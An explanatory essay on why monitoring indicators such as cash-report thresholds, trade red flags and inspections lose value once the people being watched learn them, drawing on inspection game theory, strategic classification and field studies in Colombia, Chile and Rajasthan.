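# How Monitoring Indicators Lose Value Once Actors Know What Is Watched

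## What is a monitoring indicator, and how can it stop working?

A monitoring indicator is an observable sign that an authority uses to decide whom to examine more closely. Tax offices, customs services, bank supervisors and arms inspectors all depend on such signs because they cannot examine everyone and most of the conduct that worries them is hidden. For example, a bank clerk who cannot see where a bag of cash came from can still count it, and an exporter of computer chips who cannot follow each crate to its final owner can notice that the buyer's company is three weeks old.

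The arrangement works as long as the sign and the conduct go together. People who learn the sign can sometimes change what the authority sees and carry on with the rest. An adaptation is any change of behaviour that people make because they know what an authority watches. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, and Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". A customs service cannot tell from the law whether a published warning sign will lose a tenth of its value over ten years or most of it within a month. It needs a rough estimate of that speed to decide what to publish or how often to replace its signs.

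### Four common forms

The simplest indicator is a threshold, a number above which a duty, a control or a closer look applies. American banks must report any customer who pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Banks and other financial firms filed about 167 million such reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some AI rules also set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

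When no single number is enough, authorities publish lists of red flags and expect firms or banks to check for them. FATF and Egmont Group's *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2021) lists red flags for criminals moving their proceeds under cover of ordinary imports and exports. FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, sets international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group links national financial intelligence units. The red flags cover, among other things, the structure of a customer's business, its trading activity and its shipping documents, and a bank employee who handles trade payments can compare a customer's file with them.

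A continuously tracked signal comes from a device that reports all the time. For example, ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and a silence may prompt questions. Digital lenders in Kenya run phone apps that record how a customer calls, texts and moves about, and turn the record into a credit score. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018.

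An inspection is an in-person check at a chosen time, such as a hygiene officer's visit to a restaurant kitchen. A cook who knows the day of the visit, or which three surfaces the officer always wipes, can prepare for it. Authorities often combine different forms of indicator. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, does this in its guidance on AI chips, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which combines eleven red flags with a 10-megawatt threshold for data centres and advice to visit the site.

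### What makes a sign informative

An indicator is useful only if violators show it more often than honest actors do. Nearly every smuggler has a bank account, for example, but inspectors can't use that to identify smugglers because most honest people have one too.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 10,000 firms buy a controlled product and that 2% of them, 200 firms, divert it, meaning that they buy it for a permitted use and pass it to a forbidden user. Suppose also that 80% of diverters and 10% of honest buyers show a certain red flag. Then 160 diverters show it, and so do 980 of the 9,800 honest buyers. The chance that a flagged buyer is a diverter is

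160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 14%.

That is seven times the chance for a buyer picked at random, but six in seven flagged buyers are honest. Suppose the diverters then learn about the flag, and only 20% of them still show it. The honest buyers have no reason to change, so the same 980 show it, and the chance that a flagged buyer is a diverter falls to 40 / (40 + 980), or about 4%. Inspectors used to visit seven flagged firms on average to find one diverter, and now they must visit about 25.

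The flag's usefulness depends on the ratio between the two rates, which starts at 8 (80% against 10%) and falls to 2. At a ratio of 1 the flag is worthless, because a flagged buyer is no more likely to be a diverter than anyone else. If diverters become more careful about their paperwork than honest firms, the ratio falls below 1. A flagged buyer is then less likely than average to be a diverter, and an inspector who follows the list will do worse than one who picks buyers at random.

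The low starting figure of 14% also explains why FATF and the Egmont Group warn in their money-laundering guidance that a single indicator may not be enough to justify suspicion. If a second flag has the same rates, and the two occur independently among diverters and among honest buyers, 128 diverters and 98 honest firms show both, and the chance that a firm showing both is a diverter rises to 57%. Combinations also lose value, and faster than single flags do. Once diverters show each flag only 20% of the time, eight of them show both, against the same 98 honest firms, and the chance falls to under 8%.

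### Three causes of decline

An indicator can stop working for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. People tend to assume that somebody is cheating, which is only one of the three.

Evasion is adaptation that breaks the law, and the people who record an indicator can engage in it as well as the people being measured. In the 1990s, Colombia's government began to score households for poverty, from 0 for the poorest to 100, using door-to-door interviews. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people and found that some scores could not be honest. One municipality interviewed roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and recorded a score of 31 for all of them, with identical answers on schooling,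 earnings and possessions. The same supervisor and the same data-entry clerk had handled every form, so local officials were more likely than the households to have falsified the answers.

Avoidance is adaptation within the law. The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, defines it in *Tax gaps* (2025) as following the letter of the law but not its spirit, and counts it separately from evasion. It attributes about 1% of the tax that went unpaid in 2023 to 2024 to avoidance and 14% to evasion, though it calls the split illustrative and bases it partly on expert judgement. Lawful adaptation also occurred in Colombia. Before local officials knew how the score worked, many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before mayoral elections. Municipalities were free to choose when to interview, and Camacho and Conover call the timing strategic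 but not necessarily corrupt. Because such conduct is within the rules, an authority that wants to stop it has to change the rules rather than punish it.

Evasion and avoidance can both take the form of displacement, in which the watched conduct moves to a place, time or channel that nobody watches. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and speeds up again beyond it has only moved the offence a few hundred metres, but this will look like a success in the camera's figures.

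The third cause is a change in the world that nobody intended. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972, and the Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the same threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Millions of ordinary transactions now exceed a threshold that once caught only large ones. Police and other agencies used the main search portal to look up only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023, though this figure doesn't measure how useful the reports were. Inflation is not the only reason so many reports are filed, because Congress and the Treasury also extended the reporting duty to more kinds of business. But the reports became less informative without criminals having to do anything. The threshold was still $10,000 in July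 2026, when members of both parties pressed the Treasury's financial-crimes chief to raise it, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*.

The invented buyers show why the causes are easy to confuse.

| What happens | Diverters flagged (of 200) | Honest buyers flagged (of 9,800) | Chance that a flagged buyer diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 160 | 980 | 14% |
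| Diverters learn the flag; 20% still show it | 40 | 980 | 4% |
| Trade changes; 40% of honest buyers now show it | 160 | 3,920 | 4% |
| Both groups clean up; 20% of diverters and 2% of honest buyers show it | 40 | 196 | 17% |

The second and third rows end at the same chance, so an agency that tracks only how often its inspections succeed cannot tell them apart, although it misses 160 diverters in one case and only 40 in the other. The number of flagged buyers distinguishes the two cases, because it falls slightly when diverters hide and more than triples when ordinary trade changes. In the last row, honest firms read the published list and put their papers in order, and the success rate of inspections rises even though four diverters in five escape notice.

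Evasion and drift can also affect the same indicator at once. Some customers split a large cash deposit into several smaller ones to keep each below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is called structuring. In 1987 the Treasury responded by telling banks to add up each customer's transactions for the day. Banks must now report deposits that look split as suspicious. Anthony (2026), a critic of the system at the Cato Institute, complained in testimony to the US House of Representatives that banks often report customers because a transaction fell below $10,000. Most honest deposits are also below $10,000, so this replacement indicator has had a false alarm problem from the start.

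### How people learn what an authority watches

The obvious way for people to learn what is being watched is to read the published indicators. Publication is often deliberate, because a bank cannot check for red flags that nobody has told it about, but the people it checks can read the same document. People can also learn the indicators without publication. Someone who goes through an inspection sees what the inspector looked at and ignored. Björkegren and colleagues cite work by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) on Chilean fish vendors, who under heavier enforcement of a sales ban learned how the enforcement worked and got better at defeating it. People also learn from what happens to others, for example in court, where a prosecutor usually has to explain how investigators came upon the case. In consumer lending, people learn through gossip and websites, and Björkegren and colleagues counted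 more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score".

The damage from publishing an indicator is easier to study than the damage from actors learning by experience what is watched, because publication has a date and such learning mostly does not. This may make publication look worse than it is, since a secret indicator may lose just as much value with no identifiable start date.

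### What would prove that publication was the cause

If an indicator performs worse after it is published, that is weak evidence that publication caused the decline, because prices rise and trade patterns shift over the same period. Authorities also choose an indicator because it fitted past cases well. Part of that fit was luck, so the indicator will do somewhat worse on new cases even if no violator ever hears of it. To attribute the decline to publication, a researcher needs to compare the same people before and after they learned of the indicator, or people who learned of it with similar people who did not.

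Colombia comes close on the first count. The government gave local officials the scoring formula some time after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover find no reliable jump in the number of families at the cut-off of 47 before then, but a sharp one appears from 1998 and grows each year. To check whether the country had become poorer, they also computed the score from national household surveys, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low result. Those scores run smoothly through 47 in all three survey years, which rules out economic change as an explanation. However, over the same years residents were learning that they needed a low score and not merely an interview, which gave politicians more reason to cheat. No group of towns went without the formula, so the two influences are hard to separate, though the timing favours the formula as the explanation.

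Random assignment removes the difficulty. In Nairobi, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and paid them if an app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. Everyone knew what the app was trying to guess, but only a randomly chosen group saw how it guessed, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the study. That group received the formula in plain language, stated as how many shillings more or less they would earn for every ten calls or texts, and sliders to try out different behaviour. The other group received no further information. Nobody who had seen a formula later entered the uninformed group for the same guess, a precaution against the kind of leakage that spoils comparisons outside a laboratory.

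Disclosure cut the accuracy of an ordinary prediction rule by 23% on average, and that of a rule designed to allow for manipulation by about 8%. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) reports in its summary of the experiment that people without the formula often changed their behavior in the wrong direction. So the loss of accuracy came from disclosure itself, and in this setting it was moderate. But participants risked no penalty and could win at most 1,000 shillings, and the app predicted income poorly to begin with, since phone habits explained only about 2% of the differences between people. A smuggler with millions at stake has more reason to study the rule, but also more to lose by getting it wrong.

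Stock markets allow a third comparison, between places. Researchers publish patterns that predict which shares will do well, and traders who read about a pattern can lawfully trade on it until it disappears. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, followed 241 such patterns in 39 national markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere could read the same journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept them from using the patterns in the other markets. If so, knowledge of an indicator does little damage until someone can easily act on it.

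Most indicators in law enforcement have no comparison to support them, and agencies' records make one hard to build afterwards. In the invented example of the buyers, suppose that the authority inspects every flagged firm and no others. It catches 160 diverters in the first year, but only 40 in the second, after the diverters learn what the flag is. Every diverter in its files was flagged in both years, so the flag looks as good as ever, and the drop looks like successful deterrence. But among the firms it never inspects, the share that are diverters has risen from about one in 220 to one in 56. The authority could find that out only by inspecting some unflagged firms at random.

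## When does theory say it is better to announce what is watched?

In economic theory, announcing what an authority watches can ruin a measure or prevent violations that secrecy would not. The result depends largely on how thinly the authority has to spread its checks and how hard it is for the people being watched to change what the authority sees.

### Goodhart's remark and Lucas's argument

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, for example with or without savings deposits, and each central bank targeted the measure that had moved most steadily with national income until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 would explain some of that, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked worst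 in the measures the central banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the line as a joke, based on limited observation. The popular wording about measures and targets came from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that people now use the term "Goodhart's law" so widely that its meaning may be ambiguous.

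Goodhart's original observation is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because central banks targeted the steadiest measures of money, and an indicator chosen for its past fit tends to do worse afterwards anyway. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), describes Andersen's comparison of several developed economies, which found that in each country the targeted measure behaved differently from the untargeted ones. That fits Goodhart's observation, but the doubt remains because no country chose its target at random.

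Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) supplied the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. Economists estimate from past data how people respond to prices, taxes and incomes. Lucas pointed out that these estimates depend on the policy people expected when they made their decisions. If the policy changes, people decide differently and the old estimates no longer hold. Suppose a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge. Households that plan around their long-run income hardly cut their spending, so they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income. A forecaster who uses the old share will predict too large a fall in spending.

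Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". If a government changes course without explanation, people work out the new policy gradually, and outsiders cannot predict how they will respond. If it announces a rule that people understand, economists have some hope of forecasting the response. A predictable response can still be harmful, however, so an inspector gains from an announcement only if the violators' predictable response is to stop.

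### An inspector with too little capacity

Game theorists study this with the inspection game, a model of an inspector who cannot look everywhere and a potential violator who decides whether to take the risk. A violator gains v if the inspector does not come and pays a penalty F if the inspector does. If the chance of an inspection is p, the violator can expect to gain

(1 − p)v − pF,

and this is zero or less when p is at least v/(v + F). If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, the inspector needs a chance of 1/5, or 0.2.

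Suppose an inspector covers two warehouses, A and B, with different operators, but can make only three visits every ten weeks, or 0.3 a week. If the inspector divides the visits evenly, each operator faces a 0.15 chance of a visit each week and can expect to gain 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 from a violation, so both violate. If the inspector instead announces that all the visits will go to A, the operator there can expect 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and complies, while B's operator violates freely. The announcement halves the number of violations with the same staff. It is necessary because if the inspector quietly sent every visit to A while both operators still believed in an even split, both would violate.

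With a capacity of 0.4, the advice reverses. An even split gives each warehouse the 0.2 it needs, whereas concentrating on A would needlessly leave B open.

| Total capacity | Violations if the inspector splits visits evenly | Violations if the inspector announces that all visits go to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The benefit can be much larger than one half when there are more sites. With 100 warehouses and 15 visits a week, an even split again gives each warehouse a 0.15 chance of a visit and deters nobody. The inspector could instead name 75 warehouses and give each a 0.2 chance, which deters all 75. With a higher penalty of 9, a 0.1 chance is enough, so 15 visits can deter all 100 warehouses and the inspector doesn't need to choose among them.

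### Exams and speed checks

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the policing of speeding drivers as a metaphor for school exams. An exam has room for only a few questions, just as an inspector can check only a few things. If any topic might come up, a pupil who finds learning hard may decide that no single topic is likely enough to be worth the effort, and learn nothing. If the teacher announces the topics, the pupil learns those. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find the desired action hard, which for struggling pupils means announcing exactly what the test requires. It is better not to tell pupils who learn easily, because a small chance of a question is enough to make them study everything, and an announcement lets them skip the other topics.

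*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) examines when police should watch some people closely and others hardly at all, even though both groups are equally likely to offend. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. Police can check 50 people. If they check at random, everyone has a one-half chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend. Suppose instead that half of the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, and that eye colour is unrelated to crime. If police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend.

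Whether this works in general depends on how crime responds to each extra unit of policing. If each increase in the chance of a check deters fewer people than the last, police do best to watch everyone at the same rate. If small increases deter hardly anyone and larger ones deter many, police do better to divide people into two groups, watch them at different rates and tell them so. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that more than two groups almost never help. The warehouses are an extreme case of the second pattern, since no chance of a check below 0.2 has any effect.

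Lazear considered only schemes in which the topics left out have no chance of appearing. Eeckhout and colleagues show that it is usually better to give them a small chance. In the warehouse example, deterring the operator at A takes only 0.2 of the inspector's 0.3, and the spare 0.1 does not deter the operator at B if that operator also gains 1. But if B's operator gained only 0.4, a chance of about 0.09 would be a sufficient deterrent, so the spare 0.1 would be enough.

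The argument requires that people cannot easily move between the groups, as when the groups are defined by eye colour. If a smuggler can use either warehouse, announcing which one is watched will only move the smuggling to the other.

Eeckhout and colleagues had data from a place where drivers could not easily avoid announced speed checks by changing their route or travel time. Between 2000 and 2003, police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced some of their radar checks in newspapers, on the radio and online. An announcement named a stretch of highway and a six-hour period, but not the direction, the exact hours or the position of the radar machine. Police usually hid the machine so that drivers could not brake for it and speed up again. Drivers could have taken country roads or travelled hours earlier or later, but slowing down by 20 km/h added only about three minutes to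 a 40-km stretch.

Drivers had a roughly 20 to 24% chance of being checked on an announced stretch, compared with 1 to 2% at other times, a more than 14-fold increase. The announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by between 2 and 19%, depending on the road and the statistical method. The direction of the effect supports the theory, but its size is modest for a measure that drivers could hardly avoid. The case for crackdowns also depends on how speeding would have responded to other levels of policing, which the data cannot show. Eeckhout and colleagues infer that response from the behaviour of the police, who used a high and a low rate of checks, as the theory predicted.

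### When people can change the sign

Unlike the inspectors in these models, who see the truth when they look, an authority that relies on an indicator sees only a sign that people may be able to fake. Computer scientists call the resulting problem strategic classification.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy "an attic full of unread books". In the model, the authority publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person can then change what the authority sees, but does so only if the change leads to acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. The authority knows this beforehand and chooses the rule that will sort people best after they have reacted.

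Suppose a school wants families that own more than 100 books, and every family would pay up to the price of 60 books for a place. If the school publishes a minimum of 100, any family with more than 40 books can buy its way in. If the school publishes a minimum of 160, a family with 101 books buys 59 more and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 61 and doesn't. The higher minimum admits exactly the families the school wanted, but those with 101 to 159 books have to buy up to 59 books they have no other use for.

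The solution fails if books are free, because no minimum would then keep anyone out. It also fails if families differ too much in what they can spend. A rich family that would buy 200 books for a place can meet the minimum of 160 even if it starts with none, so the school ends up measuring wealth. Hardt and colleagues assume that the authority knows what changes cost people, which an agency dealing with smugglers rarely does. They tested how much errors in these assumed costs matter, using spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the costs on the revenue that spammers would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, has a high cost because the message is useless to the spammer without it. Their rule beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were wrong and there was only a little gaming.

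Goodhart returned to the problem almost fifty years after his joke. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) propose judging each candidate formula on the data as they would look after people had responded to that formula, instead of on the original data. The rule that held up better after disclosure in the Nairobi experiment also allowed for people's responses in advance, so the approach can work on real people, at least when the stakes are small.

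### What a fake costs

The two kinds of model fit together. Suppose that a violator must also spend c on a fake, such as false paperwork, to pass as honest, and that an inspection would expose it. The chance of inspection that the authority needs falls from v/(v + F) to

(v − c)/(v + F).

In the warehouse example, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, a fake that costs 0.5 reduces the chance of inspection needed to deter an operator from 0.2 to 0.1. The inspector with a capacity of 0.3 can now deter both operators and has no reason to leave one alone. If the fake costs 1 or more, nobody will buy it even without inspections. A known indicator therefore keeps its value if faking it costs more than the violator stands to gain, and inspections have to make up any shortfall. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy can reliably make up that shortfall, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer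 them from decisions, but they accept that some cases may need it.

An indicator can work against small violators and fail against large ones, because violators will fake it only if they gain more than the fake costs. If faking it costs 0.5, the indicator stops everyone who would gain less than that, and those who still get through are the ones who gain the most. Reusing a fake also weakens the indicator. A fake that costs 5 isn't worthwhile for a single violation that gains 1, but if it serves for ten such violations, it costs only 0.5 for each.

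Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add the possibility that people can meet the standard honestly. In their example, an applicant, say for a loan, needs a higher score. Earning a credential costs the applicant 0.6, while faking an income figure costs 0.3 and misreporting assets 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught costs 1, so a fake that fails leaves the applicant 2 worse off than one that succeeds. If the lender checks 5% of claims, misreporting assets costs 0.2 plus an expected loss of 0.1, so the applicant lies. If the lender checks 40%, the same lie costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20%, when lying and earning both cost 0.6.

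In this constructive case, people learn from the published indicators what to improve. A cook who knows which surfaces the hygiene officer wipes will probably find it easier to clean them than to fake a clean result, though the rest of the kitchen may stay dirty. But this case applies only to people who can get what they want honestly. A borrower can get a loan, and a restaurant can stay open, by complying. A trader who wants to supply a forbidden user has no honest way to do so, and can be deterred only by the difficulty and expense of faking compliance, the chance of a check and the penalty. Published indicators are therefore likely to improve the conduct of careless firms much more than that of determined violators.

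### Where the assumptions fail

All these models assume that those being watched know the chance of a check. If they overestimate it, an honest announcement can reduce compliance. Two warehouse operators who face a chance of 0.15 but believe it is 0.25 will both comply until they learn the true figure. Some criminologists defend crackdowns on these grounds. Eeckhout and colleagues cite Lawrence Sherman, who recommended that police publicise a crackdown and then withdraw in secret, but warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. If announcements worked mainly by making drivers more alert, drivers in Flanders should also have slowed down on other roads on the same days. They did not, which counts against that version of the bluff theory, at least for drivers who could look up the schedule.

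The inspector must also keep to the announced plan. Once A's operator complies, visits to A find no violations, while B has many. An inspectorate that has to justify its budget by the number of violators it catches will be tempted to go to B instead, and if A's operator expects this, the announcement stops working. Few agencies have as much reason to resist that temptation as the Belgian police, who fixed their schedule at least a month ahead, did not keep the revenue from fines and appear to have carried out every planned check.

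The models assume that penalties are certain and collectable. If a violator trades through a company with no assets and can abandon it, the effective penalty F is close to zero, and the chance of inspection needed to deter the violation, v/(v + F), rises towards 1. Raising the legal penalty does not help then. Higher penalties can also hurt honest people, because real checks sometimes accuse the wrong person. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that bears none of this harm will prefer severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts the harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks. The difference matters whenever most of the people an indicator flags are honest.

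The warehouse example also has a single inspector. Two agencies with a capacity of 0.15 each, one at each warehouse, deter nobody, although they could secure one warehouse by combining their capacity. The models also describe a single round, so nobody gets better at cheating. The Chilean fish vendors did get better, and a fake usually becomes cheaper as people practise it or sell it to one another. Suppose the inspector divides a capacity of 0.3 evenly because a fake costs 0.5. As the cost falls to 0.25, both operators keep complying, so the inspector notices nothing. If it falls any further, both start to violate at the same time. In a real population the change would be more gradual, because people differ in what they stand to gain, but a long record of compliance would still be poor evidence that an indicator is safe.

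## What do field experiments show when people learn how they are watched?

Inspectors cannot work out from theory how quickly faking gets easier. Researchers have measured this in a few places by introducing a new check and tracking what people did as they got used to it. The most detailed of these studies followed fish vendors in Chile for one month.

### Thirty days in the Chilean fish markets

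Chile bans catching or selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Fishermen work at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, finds it easier to check the outdoor markets where vendors sell the catch. Vendors travel in groups called circuits, which might set up in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. For the 2015 ban, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections and left the other 23 without. Two officials checked every fish stall in a market, and a vendor caught with hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

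The researchers also randomly varied the timing and frequency of inspections. Officials were to visit 39 circuits on the same days every week and 44 on days that changed. Separately, 34 circuits were to get about two visits a week and 49 were to get one. Some neighbourhoods received letters, flyers and posters asking shoppers to respect the ban.

Inspectors could not record what vendors did out of their sight, so 29 "mystery shoppers" tried to buy hake at the stalls about 900 times. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the usual customers. They asked for hake even when none was on display, and they did not know which markets Sernapesca was inspecting. Inspectors reported illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate the shoppers found.

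Sales fell during September even in the circuits without inspections, so the figures below show how much more the share of stalls selling hake fell in inspected circuits, in percentage points. The ranges follow from the standard errors that Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report.

| Measure | Hake counted | Extra change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Visible on the stall | −17.8 | −33.9 to −1.7 |
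| Inspections | In any form | −13.0 | −30.4 to +4.4 |
| Inspections on fixed days | In any form | −6.0 | −22.3 to +10.3 |
| Inspections on changing days | In any form | −19.2 | −37.6 to −0.8 |
| Frequent inspections | In any form | −7.0 | −25.6 to +11.6 |
| Infrequent inspections | In any form | −16.2 | −33.8 to +1.4 |
| Letters, flyers and posters | In any form | −13.1 | −27.6 to +1.4 |

Inspections clearly reduced the hake that an inspector could see. The range for their effect on hake in any form includes zero, so the trial does not establish that inspections as a whole reduced illegal sales.

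The shoppers found that some vendors kept the fish in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said they had bought it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who gave this excuse. Few of the shoppers believed it, since many vendors told them that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer it. In inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. In uninspected markets more than 10 km from any inspected one, no vendors sold either.

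Vendors took up these tricks gradually. Hiding and freezing were rare at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake did one or the other, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did. That share rose partly because the vendors who had sold openly were dropping out, but hidden and frozen sales also grew as a share of all stalls.

Vendors did not respond to the letters and posters by hiding fish, because a cooler hides hake from inspectors but does not help sell it to customers who have decided not to buy it. The campaign reduced sales by about as much as inspections did, at a cost of $4.98 per fish saved compared with $6.05 for inspections. The Chilean government decided to expand the campaign the following year.

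### Predictable visits and frequent visits

Predictability made the clearest difference. Fixed schedules had an effect of 6.0 points, compared with 19.2 points for changing schedules (p = 0.036 for the difference). Inspectors logged an average of about 2.4 visits to circuits on fixed days and 2.7 to circuits on changing days, so the number of visits can explain little of the gap. Changing the days cost Sernapesca more because it had to keep staff on call, but the cost per fish saved was $4.51, compared with $13.11 under fixed schedules.

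The likely reason is displacement. Later in the month, vendors sold more hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors never visited than in those they did. This comparison is weaker than the main one because Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for its own convenience.

In their abstract, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak give equal prominence to a more surprising claim, that frequent inspections work less well than infrequent ones. The evidence for this is much weaker. A gap as large as the one between 7.0 and 16.2 points would appear in more than a quarter of trials even if frequency made no difference (p = 0.28). VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021), a short research summary, repeats the claim without mentioning this uncertainty. The weekly figures are consistent with the claim, since the two groups behaved alike early in September and differed later, as they would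 if frequently visited vendors learned faster. However, the researchers did not specify their tests of learning in advance, so the pattern is more likely to be due to chance than if they had. A more cautious conclusion is that the extra visits brought no detectable benefit, although they raised the cost from about $53,000 to $100,000.

The inspectors also did not fully follow the plan. Their logs show no visit to 31% of the circuits assigned to inspection, and at least one visit to 22% of the circuits that should have had none. Some visits may have gone unrecorded. If the logs are right, the trial probably understates the effect inspections would have if the inspectors always turned up.

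### How a visit can teach a vendor to cheat

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model that adds learning to the inspection game. As before, v is the gain from a violation and F the penalty. A vendor doesn't know the chance of a visit, so estimates it from past visits; call the estimate p. A vendor who sells openly can expect

v − pF,

since in this model the vendor keeps the gain even after a fine. A vendor who hides the fish pays a cost c and escapes a share g of the fines, and can expect

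v − pF(1 − g) − c.

The share g grows as a vendor goes through more visits and notices, for example, that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back. In the researchers' simulations, the fine is 18, hiding costs 0.1, and an experienced vendor escapes 70% of fines. The expected results for a vendor who gains 1 are as follows.

| Vendor's estimate of the chance of a visit | Sell openly | Hide the fish, with experience |
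|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.15 | −1.70 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | −8.00 | −1.80 |

A vendor who puts the chance at 0.15 and knows no tricks stops selling hake, because open sales lose 1.7. With the same estimate and experience of the inspectors' habits, the vendor gains 0.09 and resumes selling. At an estimate of 0.5, even the experienced vendor stops selling.

Experience therefore raises the amount of inspection an authority needs. An estimate above 1/18 (about 0.056) is enough to stop the inexperienced vendor, but stopping the experienced one takes an estimate above 0.9/5.4 (about 0.167), which is three times as high.

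Each visit discourages hake sales by raising the vendor's estimate of the chance of another visit, but it also teaches the vendor about loopholes. In the simulations, vendors learn little from their first four visits and gain most of their knowledge from the next three. A vendor with a 0.5 chance of a visit each period reaches the sixth visit after about 12 periods, and one with a 0.3 chance after about 20. Between roughly the 12th and 24th periods, the frequently visited vendors sell more hake because only they know the loopholes. After that they sell less, because both groups know the loopholes but the frequently visited vendors expect more visits. So even in the model, frequent visits backfire only temporarily, but a one-month ban falls within that time. An authority enforcing a permanent rule has more reason to care about the later period, when frequent visits do better.

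Learning also changes where the authority should send its inspectors. Suppose that vendors sell in two markets, that inspectors can divide a total inspection chance of 0.2 between the markets, and that vendors estimate the inspection rates correctly. An even split gives each market a chance of 0.1, which stops inexperienced vendors in both. Once vendors have learned to escape 70% of fines, 0.1 stops nobody but 0.2 is still enough, so the inspectors would do better to send all their visits to one market. If they kept the old schedule, compliance would fall from full to none, even with the same staff and the same law.

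The model assumes that inspectors never learn, which favours the vendors. In the trial, inspectors followed their usual routine all month. If Sernapesca had told its staff to open every cooler and to fine people for frozen hake as well, vendors would have needed a new and possibly more expensive trick.

### Nurses whose managers excused them

In a monitoring scheme in rural Rajasthan, India, the people in charge did more to undermine it than the nurses being monitored. Government health posts in Udaipur district were closed 56% of the time in 2002 to 2003, mostly because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how a charity, Seva Mandir, tried to reduce these absences. It put tamper-proof time and date stamping machines in randomly selected posts, and nurses had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day. The district's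 chief medical officer announced that a nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for every absence, and would be suspended if it happened in a second month.

The researchers checked attendance by sending staff to the posts unannounced, with a camera. In posts with one nurse, monitored on Mondays, 59% of nurses were present on those days during the first six months of checks, compared with 30% in similar posts without machines. Over the next eight months, attendance was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were, if anything, less likely to be at work than the others. In posts with two nurses, the machine tracked the newer one on three days a week. The effect there lasted longer but had also disappeared by July 2007.

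As real attendance fell, the official records did not show more absence, because two other entries grew instead. The first was "machine problems". A nurse had to meet the charity's staff at the post to get a new machine, so a nurse with a broken one could escape monitoring altogether by staying away. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. The larger entry was "exempt days", on which a nurse had other official duties. Local health centres were supposed to verify these, but they accepted a growing number of surveys and immunisation rounds that nobody could check. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings, which they could check, had not risen.

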